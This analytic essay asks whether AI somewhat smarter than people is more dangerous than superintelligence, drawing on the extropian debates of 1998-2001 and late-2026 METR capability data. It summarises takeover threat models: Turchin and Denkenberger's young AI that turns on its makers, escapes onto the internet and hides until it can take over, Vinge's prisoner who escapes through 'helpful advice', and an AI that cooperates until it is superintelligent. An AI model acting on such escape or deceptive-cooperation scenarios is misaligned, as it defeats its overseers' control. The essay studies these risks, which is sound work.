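# Dangers of passing through moderately superhuman levels of intelligence

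## The range between human level and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) somewhat smarter than people may be more dangerous than AI far smarter than people. The opposing view is that smarter AI is always more dangerous.

Some writers worry about a system skilled enough to cause a catastrophe but with too little foresight, or too insecure a position, to hold back from one. They suggest that a more intelligent system might see further and have less to fear. Others answer that people could at least fight the less intelligent system. In remarks included in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says that if AI systems go through a cycle of improving themselves, she expects those at the end of it to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower human civilisation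 very easily.

The extropians, a circle of technological optimists who hoped to outgrow human limits, were arguing the point in the 1990s. They used "transhuman" for a mind somewhat beyond the human range, whether a person's or a machine's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the word similarly, describing transhumans as transitional beings between unaugmented humans and "posthumans" of vastly greater capacities (Bostrom 2005).

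### Where the range lies

"Moderately superhuman" means better than the best humans at most intellectual work, but not so far ahead that human resistance is hopeless. This intermediate range is below superintelligence, which means a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field.

Someone could in principle find the lower edge of the range by giving machines and experts the same work. The upper edge also depends on the defenders, because a system that meets no effective opposition where computer networks are insecure might meet a good deal where they have been hardened. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes nearly the same range as the period when AI modestly exceeds human capability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. The essay predicts that this period will last years, if not decades, and calls it make-or-break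 for AI risk, in part because people would get practice at managing systems smarter than themselves.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, distinguished weak from strong superhumanity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. He also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

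Strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind than a human one, though Vinge admitted he could not say precisely what it would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce a single human insight in a thousand years of thought, but he allowed that rewiring it first might change the result. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only weak superhumanity, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow.

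Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity doesn't match the one between the intermediate range and superintelligence, because he was classifying minds by design rather than by whether people could still resist them. A weakly superhuman mind, human-like but running at a million times human speed, might be impossible to resist. People might still be able to defeat a strongly superhuman mind if it were only slightly better in kind and ran at ordinary speed.

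*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, divides the future of AI into narrow AI, young AI and mature AI. Young AI has capabilities slightly above the human level, is already improving itself, and must fight for its own survival. In their account, it begins as a "seed" that improves itself, probably with its makers' help. At some point it turns against them, stays confined to their computers for a while, escapes onto the internet, and hides there until it is strong enough to take over. It is short of time throughout, because its owners may switch it off and other AIs may overtake it. If, as they roughly guess, a hundred teams are competing, all within two years of one another, the typical gap between one success and the next would be about seven days.

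This idea is narrower than the intermediate range because it involves self-improvement or rebellion, which a moderately superhuman system need not attempt. It is also wider, because "young" here includes any AI that surpasses *most* humans, even if it doesn't surpass the best.

They also estimate that AI risk will peak between the appearance of the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI or a group of AIs reaches global power, and will diminish later. This estimate is a judgement. They counted no accidents and fitted no model, and the same introduction leaves the relative probability of the various risks to future work. Their stated reason is that an AI already in charge of the world will probably not halt or break down. That reason doesn't address the earlier rise in risk, and it supports only part of the later decline, because their own table places the "paperclip maximizer",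 the standard example of a superintelligence that ruins the world for the sake of a trivial goal, after the seizure of power.

The estimate is also hard to use as support for the first claim because Turchin and Denkenberger define their window by a starting event and an ending event, and an AI could become superintelligent well before the ending event. They acknowledge this, noting that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage and might turn on them only once it is a full-grown superintelligence. The danger could therefore peak before an AI gains global power but after it has passed the intermediate range.

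### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

Calling the intermediate range more dangerous might mean that it has a higher hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year while moderately superhuman systems are the best that exist. It might instead mean that the total risk over all the years spent in the range is higher, or that a catastrophe there would do more harm. Invented figures for three successive periods show how much these measures can differ.

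| Best AI in existence | Chance of catastrophe per year | Length of period | Total chance | Deaths if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About human level | 1% | 20 years | 18% | 100 million |
| Moderately superhuman | 4% | 2 years | 8% | 1 billion |
| Superintelligent | 0.1% | first 50 years | 5% | 8 billion |

The moderately superhuman period has the highest hazard rate, forty times that of the superintelligent period. The human-level period has the highest total risk because it lasts so long, and superintelligence brings the worst outcome. Each total comes from multiplying the yearly chances of getting through. Two years at a 4% risk leave a 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, chance of escape. If the middle period lasted ten years at the same rate, its total risk would be about 34%, the highest of the three. Multiplying each period's total risk by its death toll gives about 390 million expected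 deaths for superintelligence, 78 million for the middle period and 18 million for the human-level period.

So a person can consistently accept that the hazard rate peaks in the middle and still fear superintelligence more. Turchin and Denkenberger's estimate combines two of the meanings, since they expect both the probability and the seriousness of AI failures to peak. But seriousness can vary little under their definition, which counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. If disasters that leave most people alive also count, seriousness can vary more, and this may well weigh against the first claim, because some people are more likely to survive where resistance has some chance of success.

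### Why "level" is a simplification

Describing AI as "somewhat" or "far" above human level assumes a scale with equal units, like degrees on a thermometer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that AI has such a scale. No test of AI has equal units, so a small increase in score may mean a large change in what a system can do, or hardly any. Scores can still rank systems roughly. A rough ranking is enough to show that a machine has passed the best humans at some kind of work, but not by how much, which is what the two opposing claims disagree about.

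The lead also varies with the kind of work. Second Thoughts points out that computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers but by a much smaller margin at chess. The AI systems of late 2026 are lopsided in a stranger way. In November, the AI commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same post calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest leading model, highly intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness.

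AI agents' success rates vary widely even within a single field. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models. They succeeded 25% of the time, without human help, at writing the software that runs and serves finished models.

A system's "level", then, is an average over very uneven abilities, and two systems with the same average could pose quite different dangers. One might be superhuman at finding software flaws but poor at foreseeing the consequences of exploiting them. "Moderately superhuman" can still describe a system that is better than the best people in most fields, as long as readers don't assume it is better in all of them or by the same margin.

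### The systems of late 2026

The best-known measure of AI ability is based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's founding paper on the method, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. METR then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

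Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). At 80% success, the same curves give horizons of 49 and 70 minutes. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that this was because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed the human times for those, while the newest models were solving nearly all the tasks in the set. On its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats figures above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks and warns that it may measure a new model late or skip it.

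The growth rate of AI time horizons is known more reliably than the horizon of any single model. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 changed less, from 165 days to 131. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 AIs that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from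 30 minutes to 5 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that required judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

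Everyday research work inside the AI companies shows a similar shortfall. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI had published about their own use of AI. He put the 80% horizon on real tasks at around nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, while a specialist may do the same job up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which tests with clear-cut answers leave out. Even so, OpenAI's agents are improving. TechRadar reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, twice the share in March.

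Overall, these systems fall short of the intermediate range. They have reached it in some areas, especially mathematics, but their research judgement is still below that of good human researchers, and OpenAI itself still describes people as central to the work. Estimates of how long this will last differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at not far below 50%. Mother Jones describes a consensus, even among people who fear an AI takeover, that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

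Turchin and Denkenberger's window may have opened before AI reached the intermediate range, because they allow a seed AI to have human help. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of the company's own models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, also think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, though, AI is already speeding up the development of its successors while it is still worse than people at deciding what is worth trying.

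## How extropians and early transhumanists argued about it

The extropians, who gathered around the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s, expected science to free people from ageing and death. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More said that he now found superlongevity, superintelligence and "self-sculpting" the most urgent issues. The extropians did much of their arguing on an open email list, where members criticized one another's posts line by line, often within hours. Some hoped to become superhuman minds themselves, so they had a personal stake in who should do so first.

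### Whether there would be a middle stage

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson ran a debate on Vinge's "Singularity", the creation of superhuman minds, after which Vinge expected people to find progress much harder to understand. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists more than thirty people Hanson invited to comment, including the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Anyone on the extropians' list could then join in for two weeks. They argued mostly about speed, which bears on danger because it determines how long people would have to live alongside minds only slightly ahead of their own.

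More was sure that human-level AI would come at some point, but he doubted that it would lead at once to drastically superintelligent minds. Most people who heard Vinge's idea instead questioned whether machines could ever reach the human level, and had little trouble accepting the jump beyond it.

In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught AI theorist in his teens, called More's objection the best anyone had raised. He had been sketching a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and rewrites itself until it is more intelligent. He thought "human-level" was a misleading label for such a program, because if it had every human ability, it would also have a computer's speed at running algorithms, and the combination would already be well past the transhuman stage.

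Yudkowsky then proposed that an AI's power (its raw computing power) and efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power) together determine its intelligence. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, which raises its intelligence again. He expected this loop to stall at first, while the AI could refine its existing abilities but did not understand its own overall design. Once it understood the design, it could give itself new abilities, and he thought it would then "go all the way".

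Hanson asked why the growth should be so abrupt. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that each gain in intelligence either yields enough new efficiency to sustain further gains or fails to. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each improvement makes possible another one *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never passes two units. If *r* is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If *r* is 1.1, the total grows without limit. Slow, steady growth would require *r* to stay very close to 1 while the AI changed, and Yudkowsky thought this unlikely. He predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power.

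He gave little reason to think that *r* would not be close to 1, beyond saying that existing AI programs behaved this way. And a reaction that dies out after a tenfold gain could leave an AI at any level of intelligence, including somewhat above the human level.

How far a snap would carry the AI depends on how much spare computing power it has, so on Yudkowsky's account a badly built AI would pass through the middle stage faster than a well-built one. He imagined a first seed AI so clumsy that it needed a hundred times the power of a human brain to be barely conscious. Once it learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its old intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, leaving the rest for growth. A well-written AI might match people on a tenth of a brain's power, with none to spare. It might then stay at the human level for years, though no more than ten, through two or three more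 doublings of computing power before breaking through.

Yudkowsky also allowed that the right amount of limited computing power could hold an AI at a transhuman level until technology advanced, though such a mind might be very slow. He didn't expect this. The halt might last if going further took vastly more power or if intelligence had an absolute ceiling, but he thought both were unlikely. If he had to guess where AIs would get stuck, he considered the human level a reasonable guess, because nearly all people are at about the same level and this might reflect some universal obstacle. But he predicted that the AI would break through below the human level, pass it quickly, and halt only when it was intelligent enough to develop new technology very fast.

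Hanson doubted this because it resembled no known case of growing intelligence. He argued that smarter creatures can make any given improvement more easily, but they make the easy ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Growth also happens across a whole economy rather than in one member alone. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and big, easy ones are very rare, so he saw little reason to expect a single isolated program to find a long run of them.

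Yudkowsky replied that none of Hanson's cases involved a mind redesigning itself. Evolution optimised humans, which he called B optimising A, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself, or C optimising C. He also thought past progress was less smooth than Hanson allowed, since the Cro-Magnons had appeared suddenly and the history of AI was a handful of big successes among many failures. His reply weakens Hanson's analogy but gives little evidence that self-improvement would be sudden, because if no natural mind redesigns itself, nature has no examples of sudden self-improvement either. Yudkowsky said he was guessing about where the first bottleneck would be.

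Yudkowsky conceded more in another exchange, which survives in a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He had once written that if computers do the research that makes computers faster, they might double their speed in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed, and that no one would expect twice as many researchers next year to halve that time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his story illustrated positive feedback and didn't describe a plausible situation.

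In the same post, however, he claimed that with a brain's worth of computing power and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with transhuman scientific abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later", so the middle stage would last a year at most.

Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complex software. Damien Sullivan, another list member, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for the process to become explosive rather than exponential. Hal Finney, a programmer, came closest to describing a danger of a slow takeoff. He imagined a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, some hanging back and others trying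 to hold society together. Hanson answered that economies had always had more new ideas than they could absorb.

### The first-stage transhuman

Danger became prominent in the debate in March 1999, when a list member who signed himself den Otter was willing to sacrifice almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could "transcend", or become a Power. The extropians took the word "Power" from Vinge's fiction and used it for a mature superintelligence. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes den Otter's reasoning that no human could predict what a Power would do, so everyone else would be completely at its mercy, and the only acceptable Power was oneself. He proposed to wait out the danger on Mars, or somewhere else off the Earth, with the means to survive for at least ten years, while work on uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, continued at full speed.

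Michael Lorrey (1999), in the same thread, called the delay impractical. He argued that if everyone guards against anyone else uploading first, no one ever will, yet someone has to be first. He preferred to choose the first people carefully. He suggested interviewing them with lie detectors and voice-stress analysers about their views on integrity and keeping promises, then having them swear something like an oath of office, since he supposed that being a god was an office.

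Den Otter (1999) replied within two hours that the tests would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people. He said the rich and powerful would refuse the tests or bribe the examiners. He added that an honest, kind candidate might not stay that way, because the ethics of even a transhuman could change in ways no human could foresee. He trusted no one, so he proposed a small group who would pool their money and brains and all transcend at the same moment.

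The objection about changing ethics also applies to den Otter's own plan, because if no one can predict what an altruist will want after transcending, no one can predict what den Otter will want either. Yudkowsky told him that a Power that had once been den Otter might not be recognisable as human in origin. He also doubted that den Otter would get the chance. If only one person could become a Power, Yudkowsky argued, den Otter's odds started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred. He added that a world in which everyone reasoned like den Otter would be a "snake-pit" of mutual sabotage, and that delay would make a devastating war more likely. Yudkowsky concluded that den Otter had a better chance of getting whatever he wanted by helping to create an AI Power as fast as possible.

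That afternoon Lee Daniel Crocker, another member, asked whether he qualified for both of Yudkowsky's lists, one of sane people and one of dangerous people. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that Crocker was only on the list of sane people. He wrote that neither he nor Crocker would do anything irrevocable before having enough superintelligence to arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they had started from. Everyone else, he wrote, had to weigh the possibility that mature Powers are sensitive to initial conditions against the possibility of "some first-stage transhuman running amuck", which was his concern about den Otter.

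If mature Powers depend on their starting values, the first mind to transcend matters permanently, because a cruel founder would become a cruel Power and more intelligence would not correct it. The amok transhuman, by contrast, might have become perfectly wise with time, but it does something terrible while it has superhuman strength and only human-level judgement. This is an early version of the claim that minds somewhat smarter than people are more dangerous than minds far smarter. Yudkowsky applied it to enhanced people as well as to machines, saying the same worry bore on whether the first Power should start out as a human or an AI.

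His argument does not assume that Powers are safe. If they all reach the same truth, that truth may be bad for people, but it will be equally bad whoever becomes a Power first. Suppose, with invented figures, that any Power has a 50% chance of being benevolent, and that one candidate has a 20% chance of running amok before becoming a Power while another has a 5% chance. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is 40% with the first candidate (0.8 × 0.5) and 47.5% with the second (0.95 × 0.5). The later risk is much larger in both cases, but choosing the candidate carefully reduces only the earlier one. So someone who believes that Powers converge can sensibly focus entirely on the transhuman stage while thinking that the greater danger comes after it.

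All this depends on Powers' values converging, an idea Yudkowsky later stopped believing. If Powers keep their starting values, choosing the candidate well reduces both risks, and the final values may matter far more than what happens while they are becoming Powers.

### Uploads or AI first

By July den Otter and Yudkowsky were arguing about what kind of mind should be the first to surpass human intelligence. Den Otter wanted uploads. In the thread *IA vs. AI* ("IA" stood for intelligence amplification), he proposed uploading animals first and then human volunteers, preferably ones who did not understand what being uploaded could lead to. A group of six, or six thousand, would then upload together and raise their intelligence at the same pace, so that nobody got ahead.

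Den Otter (1999), writing on 1 August, also explained how an upload could test its upgrades. It would run copies of itself much more slowly than itself, try different settings on them, adopt the ones that worked, and repeat the process from its improved state. He admitted that this would only reduce the risk. It is still a serious proposal for getting through the transhuman range, because it breaks one leap into many small steps and leaves the faster mind in charge of the experiment. But a slow copy might seem sane during a test and prove insane later, after the original has adopted the same change.

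Yudkowsky (1999), in a post of 28 July, objected mainly to starting with a human mind at all. Human minds did not evolve to survive changes to their basic architecture, and he thought the risk of "destructive insanity" was far higher for an upgraded person than for a cleanly designed AI. He thought a faithful transition from human to Power would require a Power's help, and that anybody who uploaded before one existed was a "suicide volunteer". He wrote that he would trust an AI over an upload, and even over himself.

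On this account, the transhuman of March runs amok because people go mad when someone rebuilds their brains. But the first Power has to become one without another Power's help, so Yudkowsky proposed starting with an AI, which its makers could design for rebuilding. He did not promise that such an AI would keep the values its makers gave it. He put the chance of preserving anything in particular in a superintelligence at zero for humans and AIs alike, though he found it "a more plausible zero" for the AI. The AI's advantage lay in how it would get to superintelligence, much as his argument to Crocker would suggest.

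Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the flawed people who had programmed it. In his answer of 1 August, Yudkowsky (1999) mocked the idea that evolution was the more reliable designer, especially of an upgradable mind, which evolution had never selected for. His argument shows that a designed mind could take upgrades better than a brain does, but den Otter was asking about the first such mind anybody built, and programmers who aim for a stable mind can fail.

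They also disagreed about what a Power would do with people. Den Otter thought that humans would seem as slow and messy to a superintelligence as ants do to humans. He thought it would discard any altruism as a leftover from tribal life, then remove people because they might produce a rival. Yudkowsky replied that selfishness was also a product of evolution, and a more complicated one than altruism, so a mind without human emotions would have no particular reason to be selfish. He also wondered why Powers from older civilisations had not already consumed the Earth. He found the arguments so conflicting that he put the chance of benevolence at 50%.

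The figure was an admission of ignorance rather than a calculation. On 1 August he said it was 10% on some days and 70% on others, and that one might as well split the difference. He had once been sure that superintelligences would be nice to people. By 1999 he also held that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, although he thought AI was its best chance even on days when he put the figure at 10%.

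Den Otter compared this to stepping into a machine that kills its user nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had offered him better odds, since he gave den Otter at most a 1% chance of being among the first uploads. Den Otter estimated that his own plan gave everyone a better than 10% chance of survival, and those who took part up to 50%.

A factual disagreement about other disasters lay behind these odds. Den Otter believed that most people would survive a nuclear war and that some would survive even a war fought with nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, because they could run, hide or fight. He thought a hostile AI would kill everyone, and he called intelligence "the ultimate weapon". He argued that danger rises with intelligence because less intelligent threats leave room for error. Yudkowsky thought that self-copying nanotechnological weapons could wipe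 out all multicellular life, in which case they leave no more room for error than a Power does. Risking a war to avoid a hostile AI made sense if den Otter was right about the survivors, but not if Yudkowsky was right.

In November, in the thread *Posthumans in Nature*, Yudkowsky (1999) counted human-level AIs, human-computer hybrids, group minds and genetically engineered geniuses as "us". He wrote that they all thought in much the same style and would share one fate when the Powers arrived. He said den Otter was the only person consistent enough to admit that anyone who doesn't want AIs to transcend shouldn't want other people to, either. Den Otter (1999) corrected him slightly, saying that he objected to anyone else having a head start and that a project team transcending together would solve the problem.

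Yudkowsky's grouping can be reconciled with his fear of the first-stage transhuman if such a mind is dangerous because it is still so human, with the old instincts and much more power to act on them.

### One transhuman strong enough

Yudkowsky turned his side of the argument into a plan of action in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he kept revising in 2000. He defined success as having one or more transhumans strong enough to avert disaster and then decide what humanity should do next. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and he counted a widespread war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

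The catastrophe he had in mind was nanotechnological war, which he had argued to den Otter would be harder to avoid than nuclear war. Only two nations had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, and they had built up their arsenals gradually, so that each could always answer an attack. Any other country would need years to build such an arsenal, and others would notice. With mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory might go from nothing to a complete arsenal in hours. There would be too many players for a balance of power, and whoever struck first would have little to fear.

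Yudkowsky therefore based his timetable on when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought a determined effort might bring AI forward to between 2005 and 2010, in time to precede nanotechnology, but that no effort could bring uploading forward by thirty years. He wrote that there was too little time to be picky about what kind of Singularity people got.

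In this plan, the most dangerous period comes before any superhuman mind exists, while ordinary people hold weapons they can't control. The proposed remedy is to create a transhuman. Yudkowsky accepted the large one-time risk of creating it in order to end a risk that would otherwise continue every year. A strategic rule in an appendix to the plan also helps explain his position in March. Under this rule, an action's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities and how much better one future is than another, not on the size of the probabilities themselves.

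He also considered what to do if nanotechnology came first. One idea was to put survival stations in space before armies had nanotechnological weapons. Another was to design a seed AI in advance, ready to run on the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, so that brute force could make up for the design's lack of intelligence. He was encouraged by chess, where the computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining, by his estimate, about a billion times as many moves.

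If that failed, Yudkowsky suggested "emergency neurotranscendence". Nanotechnological devices attached to individual neurons would boost a human brain in every imaginable way until somebody was intelligent enough to write the AI or otherwise rescue humanity. The medical technology for doing this safely would probably arrive later than the weapons, so the project might have to cut a lot of corners. It would create the sort of mind he had warned about a few months earlier, a hastily upgraded human under great pressure with no Power to help. He proposed it only as a last resort, but it shows how much more he feared the war.

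### What "Creating Friendly AI" changed

In July 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute to do this kind of work, and he soon marked much of the plan as obsolete. Meanwhile, he had taken time off to write what he expected to be a short paper on making an AI benevolent. Eight months later, in April 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft more than twice as long as the rest of his work on AI design. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out in June.

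"Friendly AI" means an AI that acts to benefit people and not to harm them. Yudkowsky applied the term to every AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to everything beyond that point, "perhaps far beyond". An AI can reach that point well before the transhuman stage, while it is still much less intelligent than a person, so its makers have to think about its goals before it is a threat to anyone. They also can't count on much time afterwards, because Yudkowsky still thought that AIs might very quickly improve far past the human level.

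He then ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He wrote that such measures might work very well in the short term but would fail completely in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not constrain an AI by force. So he wanted the same kind of safety for the near-human AI, the transhuman and the Power, and at this level of the argument he proposed no separate remedy for the stages between them.

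The rule is sound for a mind that will keep growing, but it undervalues the short term if the middle stage has dangers of its own. A safeguard that holds only against a moderately superhuman AI could be very valuable if the AI stays at that level for some years, or if people need those years to finish something better. Yudkowsky did give immature AIs some attention, with one chapter on "non-malicious" mistakes and another on "Singularity-Safing", whose motto is "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass".

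The bigger change from 1999 was in what Yudkowsky thought the makers of an AI had to supply. He had told den Otter that no chosen value had any chance of surviving into a superintelligence. Now he wrote nearly three hundred pages on how to build a goal system whose benevolence would survive. He used the example of an AI that is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Readers can see that this is unfriendly only because they have a complicated human sense of what counts as friendly. An AI would need to understand that complexity too, and he no longer assumed that it would come to do so from any starting point.

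Yudkowsky kept some of his earlier hope that an AI would correct human mistakes. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all of its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and would redesign itself if somebody later wrote a better theory called *Creating Friendlier AI*. He was describing an ideal and did not promise that designers would achieve it. He had earlier expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to correct such mistakes, but he now thought designers had to build that ability into an AI.

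This changes the calculation he had given the list in March 1999. In the invented example above, choosing the steadier candidate raised humanity's chances only from 40% to 47.5%, because nothing could be done about the late risk. If good design can raise the chance of a benevolent Power from 50% to 80%, the same candidate gives a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.8). The transhuman stage is as dangerous as before, but most of the possible improvement now lies in the goals the AI ends up with. His opinion of government had changed less. The contents list puts minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) and a plus sign beside selective support.

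### Hall's harmless middle

J. Storrs Hall, who worked on nanotechnology and AI, gave the contrary view in his book *Beyond AI* (2007). In the chapter "Kinds of Minds", he uses Greek prefixes to classify AI by how it compares with human ability. "Diahuman" AI is crossing the human range, "epihuman" AI is just above the range of individual people, and "hyperhuman" AI is far above it. Epihuman AI corresponds roughly to the intermediate range.

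Hall suggests picturing an epihuman AI as the ten smartest people one knows, with their egos removed and a hundred copies made of each, so that a thousand very bright people work willingly on the same project. It can also be pictured as a single bright person with a thousand times as long for every task. Hall based the factor of a thousand on the falling cost of computing. Ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It could read a book in a second, write one in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

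Hall did not expect such an AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought about a thousand top people were then working on the basic questions of AI, so an epihuman AI could improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving AI. It would earn nothing while it did so, and like any business, it would have to choose between making money now and investing in growth. As more of these AIs appeared, they would add greatly to wealth and knowledge. But each would only match a fairly large company or a single academic field, and "no single AI would be able to rock the boat to a great degree".

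A hyperhuman AI would be a thousand epihuman ones tightly joined together, about as productive as the whole human race. It would improve itself much faster than people could. Hall compared it to the eight-hundred-pound gorilla in the old joke, which sits wherever it wants, and said the interesting question was what it would want.

Hall's reassurance about the middle stage rests on economic weight, which is a poor guide to destructive power. Large companies don't usually threaten civilisation, partly because their thousands of employees would refuse to help and partly because they have no weapon that could do it. Hall assigns all thousand minds to one willing project, which removes the first protection. Yudkowsky's fear of a lone person with a nanotechnology laboratory implies that such a weapon could be available.

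Hall's distinction between his two upper stages also raises a difficulty. A hyperhuman AI is a group of epihuman AIs that work together closely enough. On Hall's account, a thousand epihuman AIs competing in a market would be harmless, but they would be a gorilla if they joined up, even if none of them became more intelligent. His argument therefore depends on the AIs competing, or at least having no dealings with each other, throughout the middle stage. He expects many of them to exist at once but gives no reason why they would stay separate.

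Hall was probably also wrong about when AI's effects would begin. He thought AI still crossing the human range would not significantly affect the human condition, except perhaps the economy if the stage lasted long enough. The speed-up that METR's researchers reported at Anthropic, if it is real, came mostly from AI at this stage.

### How the early writers divided

Those who expected the middle stage to last were the least worried about it. More and Hanson doubted that there would be a sudden jump and, in these exchanges, didn't mention any special danger from minds slightly ahead of people. Hall described a whole economy of such minds and thought it would be safe. Yudkowsky expected the stage to last a year at most, and he feared what might happen during it. These positions are consistent, because the first transhuman would have many near-equals to hold it in check if progress were slow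 and shared, but none if progress were sudden, and then a single bad decision may be enough to cause a disaster.

Den Otter shared Yudkowsky's belief in the snap but thought that the danger kept growing with intelligence and that the only safe position was at the top. Hall also thought the hard question arose at the highest levels of intelligence, but he expected people to have a prosperous and fairly calm period to think about it.

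None of the extropians or early transhumanists argued that the danger would rise and then fall as intelligence increased. Yudkowsky came closest in March 1999, when he worried more about the transhuman's immaturity than about the values of the Power (a superintelligence). Four months later he gave the Power only even odds of being benevolent.

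## Power to cause disaster without the judgement to avoid it

In March 1999, Yudkowsky feared a transhuman with superhuman strength but only human-level judgement. An AI could end up in the same position without a sudden takeoff or a rebuilt brain if it gained the power to cause disaster before it gained the judgement to avoid it.

AI might gain the power to do irreversible harm on a huge scale at a lower level of general ability than sound judgement requires. Judgement here means foreseeing side effects, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and understanding what people meant by their instructions. A system with this power but without sound judgement could cause a catastrophe that it never aimed at. A wiser system with the same goals would have avoided it, so more intelligence would make this kind of disaster less likely.

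If a wiser system with the same goals would also have caused the disaster, its goals are at fault and better judgement will not help. Turchin and Denkenberger's table of AI risks has separate columns for failures of judgement and failures of goals, with self-improving ransomware under an AI's "errors and bugs" and the paperclip maximizer under AI whose goals conflict with human values.

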